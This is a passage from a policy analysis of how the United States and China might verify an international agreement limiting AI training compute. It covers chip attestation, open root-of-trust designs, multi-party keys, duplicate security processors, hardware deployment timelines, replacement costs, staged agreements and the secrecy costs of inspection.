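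Avellar and Grunewald suggest that their methods for checking chip exports, some of which rely on attestation, could also help monitor future AI agreements. Reusing these methods would be convenient for engineers, but it would make it harder to get China to agree, because the feature meant to prove China's compliance would also be the one the United States uses to enforce export controls against it.

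China could reduce the risk by sending every report through its own equipment and reading it before release. That would stop a chip from openly adding its location or a user's data. It might not stop a hidden message, because common signature methods use a random number that the chip generates, and a chip designed to leak secrets could encode a small amount of data in that number.

### The move towards Chinese chips

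Beijing also responded by discouraging use of the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that authorities had sent notices to a range of firms over several weeks. The guidance was strongest against using the chips for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

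The notices show that officials pressed firms to find other suppliers, but not how many Chinese accelerators those firms bought. If firms followed the advice, Chinese chips would spread first in the work that an American verifier would most want to check. To verify that work, the United States would then depend on keys held by Huawei or another Chinese company, if the chips could attest at all.

### Open designs for the root of trust

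Part of the problem is that outsiders cannot see how a chip's root of trust works. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their designs for this component, so experts from both states could check them for hidden functions and mistakes. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks.

Publishing a design does not guarantee that reviewers will find a deliberate weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest an international review in which the designers justify every choice, including why they picked one method over an equally good one. Aarne and Petrie expect this to work better for software and a processor's logic than for physical defences.

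An open root of trust would also cover only a small part of an AI chip. It could measure the GPU's firmware correctly while a hidden circuit elsewhere on the GPU bypassed that firmware. B would still need to know that the factory had built the published design and that nobody had copied the keys.

This remedy works only for new chips, because the root of trust has to be built into the silicon. The two states could add a separate open security chip to an existing server to record which software the server loaded. But for anything inside the GPU, the added chip would depend on the GPU's own report.

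### Comparing a finished chip with its design

B could check what a factory made by taking a finished chip apart, imaging its circuits in detail, and comparing their layout with the design. Engineers write the design in a hardware description language, which is code that specifies what a circuit does. Baker and colleagues treat this comparison as an unsolved problem. Design software can turn the same code into many different layouts, and a leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. B would have to distinguish harmless differences in layout from a small circuit that someone had added on purpose.

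How many chips B has to examine depends on how the maker cheats. If every chip contains a hidden function, examining one is enough, as long as B recognises the function. If the maker altered only certain chips, B would need a larger sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every 1,000, with detailed imaging for some of those. At that rate, the chance of selecting at least one altered device is about 63 per cent if 1,000 devices are altered. For the 100 altered chips that A needs, the chance is less than 10 per cent, and B would have to sample about 3 in every 100 chips to raise it to 95 per cent.

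In principle, B could do this with chips already in use, but it would need the complete design, and Nvidia has strong commercial reasons not to share it. Without the design, B could still compare several H100s. That might reveal a chip that someone altered after it left the factory, but not a function that Nvidia had built into all of them.

For new chips, the two states could also supervise production. Aarne and Petrie propose locking the manufacturing machines to the approved design, having independent parties test every security processor, and keeping a representative of each major bloc in the factory. They also propose distributing finished devices as randomly as possible, so that a state that had corrupted one batch could not buy all of it. Gloria Z cautions that if an auditor is given access to a factory, the states have to trust the auditor instead.

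Chinese inspectors would probably not be allowed into TSMC's factories, because most of them are in Taiwan. A separate security processor could be simpler than an AI chip, so the two states might be able to make it in an older factory in a location both accepted.

### Keys from several parties

Even if a chip matched its design perfectly, somebody could still have kept a copy of the signing key. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across multiple keys. For example, a chip could hold one key installed by an American organisation and another by a Chinese one, and B would accept only reports with both signatures. A would then need both organisations' help to forge a report.

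The two organisations would have to install their keys without seeing each other's. They might also want a third key from a country both considered neutral, but such a country could be hard to find. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in the sector, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China might therefore reject a key holder from any of those countries.

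Another method is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny, accidental differences between chips. The factory would not have to generate private keys and burn them into the chips, so it would have no list of them to leak. Somebody would still have to record which public key belonged to which chip, and confirm that the circuit had no hidden way to read out the private key.

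Both methods work best in new chips. With an existing H100, B could sign its own certificate for the chip's public key at installation, but this would not help if Nvidia had kept a copy of the matching private key. Extra keys also do not help if a hidden function makes the chip record its work incorrectly, because the chip will sign the false record with both organisations' keys.

### Duplicate devices from different suppliers

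To guard against false records, Aarne and Petrie propose using two security processors built to the same specification, one designed and made by each bloc. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor could falsify records only if the Chinese processor gave the same wrong output. Countries outside the two blocs could rely on the device too, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

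Aarne and Petrie give the example that duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 per cent. Protecting the circuit that compares the outputs is harder, because both states have to trust it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with each bloc supplying one.

If the device locks when the processors disagree, either bloc could stop a rival's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A device that only has to produce evidence could instead send an alarm and let the chip keep working. The two states would then have to find out which processor was at fault.

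Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build devices for the other's chips, which would give each bloc a reason to make the devices hard to defeat. They think this could work for enclosures but reject it for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

Running every job on both an Nvidia and a Huawei chip would be far too expensive because it would double the hardware, and the two chips would probably round their results differently. Duplicate security processors could be built into new AI chips or retrofitted beside existing ones, but a retrofit would miss some of what happens inside the GPU. Cankaya's plan for monitoring from outside is the most ambitious option for existing chips, since it aims to remove the need for chips that both states trust.

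### Designing the hardware together

Sufficiently suspicious states might reject every existing design, including the open ones. Aarne and Petrie think such states could jointly design new components from scratch. Each side would refuse any odd choice that the other could not justify over the alternatives. Aarne and Petrie consider joint design especially useful for the enclosure, whose security is hard to check afterwards.

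US and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss this kind of work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published by the Safe AI Forum, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how to advance "mutually trusted R&D on verification mechanisms". According to its abstract, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The abstract does not endorse current chips or call for new ones.

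Under that cautious position, the two countries could still build trust during development. If Chinese engineers had helped choose and test a security processor, Beijing would have better grounds for accepting its reports than a denial from Nvidia provides. The same would be true for Washington and a processor made in China.

Governments would have to allow their engineers to do this, and *How to Catch a GPU* warns that sovereignty concerns may become an obstacle before the technical limits do. The two countries' planned channel for AI incidents was still not operating by mid-November 2026, according to VOA, and a jointly designed security chip would require much closer cooperation.

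## Starting now or waiting for new hardware

A jointly designed security chip would give State B no evidence until State A's data centre was using it. Until then, the two states would have to rely on the chips A already owns or postpone their agreement. The choice depends on how long better hardware would take, what it would cost, and how much error B could accept in the meantime.

### How long new hardware would take

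In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimated how long dozens of verification measures would take to design and put in place.

| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and their locations | under 1 year |
| Limits on data leaving small groups of chips | under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre | under 2 years |
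| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, then about 1 year to produce and fit |
| FlexHEGs in general | 2–5 years |
| Similar security built into the AI chip | 3–5 years |

Adding a processor and enclosure would be quicker than designing a new AI chip, because a simple, slow processor is easier to produce in large numbers. But someone would first have to find the chips already in use.

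Scher and Thiergart call these quick estimates and have low confidence in most of them. They also assume political will comparable to the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Work so far has been on a much smaller scale, with philanthropists providing a few million dollars for flexHEG research. The two to three years for a retrofit would therefore start when governments committed to it, not in November 2024, when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

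Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), suggest that devices outside the AI chip might take as little as several months of focused work. They have in mind narrow-purpose devices, such as network monitors, that older factories could make. They accept that the difficulty, cost and time of installing these devices on a large scale are unknown, so several months is best read as a minimum. They expect new features on the AI chip itself to take several years, partly because companies such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part.

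*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a longer estimate, of 5.5 to 8 years, by Aarne and colleagues. They estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a way for chips to meter their own computation, and another 4 years to deploy it widely. These estimates are not fully independent, since both Scher and Aarne contributed to the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues.

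### What the two 2026 taxonomies measure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. It adapts the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (least mature) to 9 (most mature).

- **Currently deployable (levels 7–9):** physical inspection and coarse power monitoring.
- **Near-term (levels 4–6):** attestation with commercial products, and location checks that need only software. These require engineering but no basic research.
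- **Requires research and development (levels 2–3):** attestation that could withstand a state, metering on the chip, flexHEGs and proofs of how a model was trained.
- **Speculative (level 1):** requiring several parties to approve each training run cryptographically.

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore among the least mature. One rating is based partly on outdated evidence, because the taxonomy describes confidential computing on GPUs as limited to one GPU at a time, which is no longer true. Support for multiple GPUs makes the feature more useful for large models, but does not show that it could withstand an attack by State A.

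In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten ask whether a combination of measures would still work if a violation required fewer chips, but they don't rate the measures' readiness. They expect the combination would still work for chips in monitored data centres, even though it includes chip features and recomputation methods that the April taxonomy lists as unready.

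The difference arises because Koopmanschap and Barten assume that inspectors initially have continuous access to the chips, and that operators switch off any hardware nobody can verify. B would then be safe even if every security feature in A's chips failed, but A would lose the use of its data centre. They also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The April ratings are a better guide to when B could trust A's chips while they were still running.

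The two taxonomies treat power monitoring differently for a similar reason. The April taxonomy counts it as deployable because meters already exist and can reveal large clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site the meters could reveal, and find that a site with 100 H100s would blend in with millions of ordinary commercial customers.

### Why new chips would not remove the old ones

Suppose that from a certain date every new AI chip is secure, while the old ones keep running. If the world's installed computing power grows g-fold each year, the old chips' share of it after t years is

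1 ÷ gᵗ.

| Yearly growth | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 3% |

These growth rates are illustrative. At 2.5-fold growth, secure chips would supply half of all computing power after about nine months but would take more than three years to supply 95 per cent. This may partly explain why estimates of deployment time differ. Scher and Thiergart expect new chips to take over a year to become a large part of the total, while the longer estimate of four years is for "sufficiently widespread" deployment.

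The calculation also assumes that every maker adopts the secure design. If makers responsible for a fifth of new computing power did not adopt it, and total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the amount of insecure computing power would double in two years and still make up about a third of the total.

Even if every chipmaker took part, the number of old chips would not fall. *How to Catch a GPU* includes four proposed agreements that limit training. MIRI's has the lowest limit, 10^24 operations, and two others have the highest, 10^27. An H100 running at full speed performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so 32 of them could reach the lowest limit in a year, and about 32,000 could reach the highest. Those 32,000 would be roughly one in 640 of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. States would therefore have to monitor, retrofit or retire the old chips, however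 small a share of all chips they became.

### What replacement would cost

Baker and colleagues estimated that it would cost $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s, which is about how many data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023. At the same price of $30,000 per chip, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $606 billion.

This estimate is rough because the count covers several kinds of chip with different prices, and the calculation leaves out servers, installation and work lost during the change. But it could also overstate the cost, because newer chips are faster and owners would need fewer of them to restore the same computing power. Owners would also have replaced some of the old chips anyway, so they would just be paying part of the cost sooner.

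Retrofitting existing chips should be cheaper than replacing them. Cankaya's target is for outside monitoring to cost less than 10 per cent of what the hardware costs, which would be under $61 billion for all 20.2 million chips. At that rate, State A's 10,000 chips would cost less than $30 million to retrofit, compared with $300 million to replace. But nobody has yet offered the equipment at that price.

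Retiring the old chips would be much less disruptive if turnover had reduced their share of computing power from 100 per cent to 16 per cent. States might therefore monitor the old chips for the first two years after secure ones appeared, then require their owners to retire them.

### Which agreements could start with existing hardware

Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements by whether states could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

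| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
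| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States can already verify many agreements to pool resources because a joint institution usually gives its members enough information to see how it uses those resources. The main obstacle to sharing knowledge or chips is that the other state might misuse them later, and better verification would reduce that risk only a little. Weapons remain difficult to verify because they move around and states want to keep their details secret.

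The agreement between A and B belongs with the rules on data-centre computation. Those rules would need major investment in verification hardware and a neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues think this could be possible within a few years.

They reached these ratings under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that an agreement might have to cover secret military work. States might be able to verify a narrower agreement on commercial models sooner.

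### Acting now, waiting or setting a date

If the states acted now, B could begin with inspections, cameras, a register of chips and attestation from the chips that support it. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work, which need relatively little preparation. It is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a diversion of 100 chips might involve only a few people.

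B could also limit the connections between A's chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The links within each group would be fast, but the connection to the outside would carry only enough data for text requests and answers, too little for ordinary large-scale training. B could check the equipment with cameras and inspections, without seeing A's code.

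This would suit A's site, which claims to do only inference, but a limit of 10^24 operations is very low for that site. One group of 128 chips running at full speed could reach 10^24 in about 90 days without exchanging any training data with another group. The same group would need about 25 years to reach 10^26.

New training methods are also weakening this approach, because they let distant chips train together while exchanging much less data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and the INTELLECT-1 project, whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper rates outside limits on networking as "near-term", which is more cautious than Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than a year.

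Waiting would spare B from relying on chips that A might have broken. A state might prefer to wait if it thought an unreliable agreement was worse than none. But if computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year and new chips remained insecure, the world would have almost 16 times as much insecure computing power after three years.

Chip makers might also become harder to regulate. New security hardware is easiest to require while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. The April taxonomy cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key areas, and another that some Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. How long production will stay this concentrated is therefore unclear, but developing and deploying the new hardware could take much of that time.

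Waiting for new hardware would not guarantee that it is secure. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. A new design would probably have flaws too, and pilot projects would help find them before states relied on it.

A staged agreement would begin with the chips in use and require better hardware from a set date. Baker and colleagues lend some support to this course, since they think it may be feasible to fix the security of AI chips over a longer period, after states have started with methods that are closer to ready. Based on the slower end of Scher and Thiergart's estimates, the stages might be:

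1. In the first year, the states register their chips, admit inspectors, install cameras and collect attestations where possible.
2. By the end of the third year, they fit monitoring devices to existing chips.
3. From the end of the fifth year, every new AI chip has to pass an agreed security test. Old chips without a monitoring device stay under close inspection or switched off.

The states could tighten the limit as the hardware improved. At first it might be 10^26 operations. Performing that many would take A's whole site almost four months, which would be much harder to hide than diverting 100 chips. The limit could fall to 10^24 once the monitoring devices were in place and had withstood serious attacks. But if algorithms improved quickly, developers might be able to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations before the lower limit took effect.

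### False confidence and missed deadlines

Governments might trust the first stage too much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that policies that ignore determined opponents could create a false sense of security and delay better alternatives. For instance, B might receive 240,000 valid reports a day from A's chips and treat them as proof that A is complying.

Suppose B's checks have a 97 per cent chance of exposing the diversion if A cannot forge reports, but only a 3 per cent chance if A can. If B's experts think the two cases are equally likely, B's overall chance of catching A is 50 per cent. If the states published such estimates and revised them whenever researchers found a new attack, their leaders would find it harder to present the first stage as sufficient.

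The first stage could also become permanent. Companies that had paid to comply with it would have reason to oppose further expense. A chipmaker that met the early standard might lobby against a new standard that helped its competitors.

Owners might also stockpile old chips before the deadline. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, chips bought in the final year would supply 60 per cent of it when the new rule began, even without stockpiling. The agreement would therefore have to cover these chips from the start, perhaps by requiring servers to have room for a monitoring device.

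Chip makers and owners have little reason to meet a deadline unless missing it has consequences. The states could agree in advance that any new chip without an approved design must stay switched off or under close inspection. But if no design had been approved by the deadline, they would have to stop using new chips, admit more inspectors or move the date. A state that expected to lose the use of its new chips might leave the agreement.

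The states could depend less on any one design by setting a standard that lists the attacks a chip must survive, without naming a product. Harack and colleagues also think that the states could verify through the chips and through network hardware in parallel, with each method relying on a different root of trust. If researchers broke one method, B would still have evidence from the other while the states repaired the broken one.

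### When better evidence exposes more secrets

Stronger verification can also make an agreement harder to accept. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections would help because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they would also give each side opportunities to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

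An article in War on the Rocks, which covers defence and foreign policy, uses this episode to argue that every additional assurance about AI may expose strategic information. It considers an agreement much like the one between A and B, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, each side might need to know how many chips the other had, how they were connected and how heavily they were used. That information could also reveal which sites did military work and how quickly the other side could bring computing power into use in a crisis.

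Over time, even brief reports could show how often a laboratory ran experiments, and outages could show how reliable a country's chips were. The restart records that B needs from State A would also show how often A's hardware failed.

Better AI would make both detection and spying easier. If B re-analysed old records with improved software, as Cankaya proposes, even a compliant state would have to worry about what this might reveal about its legitimate work. If the states kept fewer records to protect secrets, B would have more doubts about compliance, and B's domestic opponents of the agreement could use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks.

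The article proposes a standard called "filterability". Monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the inspecting state collected, kept and disclosed. It is unproven whether this is possible between rival states. A neutral data centre would release only the results of its checks, but the inspecting state could still learn something from them if it received enough.

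More assurance does not always mean less secrecy. A guarantee processor could check A's restarts and send B only a pass or a fail, which would reveal less than raw reports from today's chips. Secrecy is therefore a stronger objection to collecting more data from current chips than to developing better hardware. But the processor would help only if A trusted it not to leak data and B trusted its result.

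Better hardware would also do little to persuade a state that expected a decisive and lasting advantage from staying ahead. War on the Rocks points out that such a state would have no incentive to warn its rival about what it was doing.

If both states did want an agreement, they could protect some secrets by delaying the reports. Harack and colleagues list the length of this delay as one of the choices states would have to make. If B received A's reports a month late, it would learn less about A's current work, and 100 diverted chips would still need almost three months to reach 10^24 operations when the first evidence arrived. But 1,000 diverted chips could reach that limit in less than 12 days, so B would learn of the diversion only after the training run had finished.
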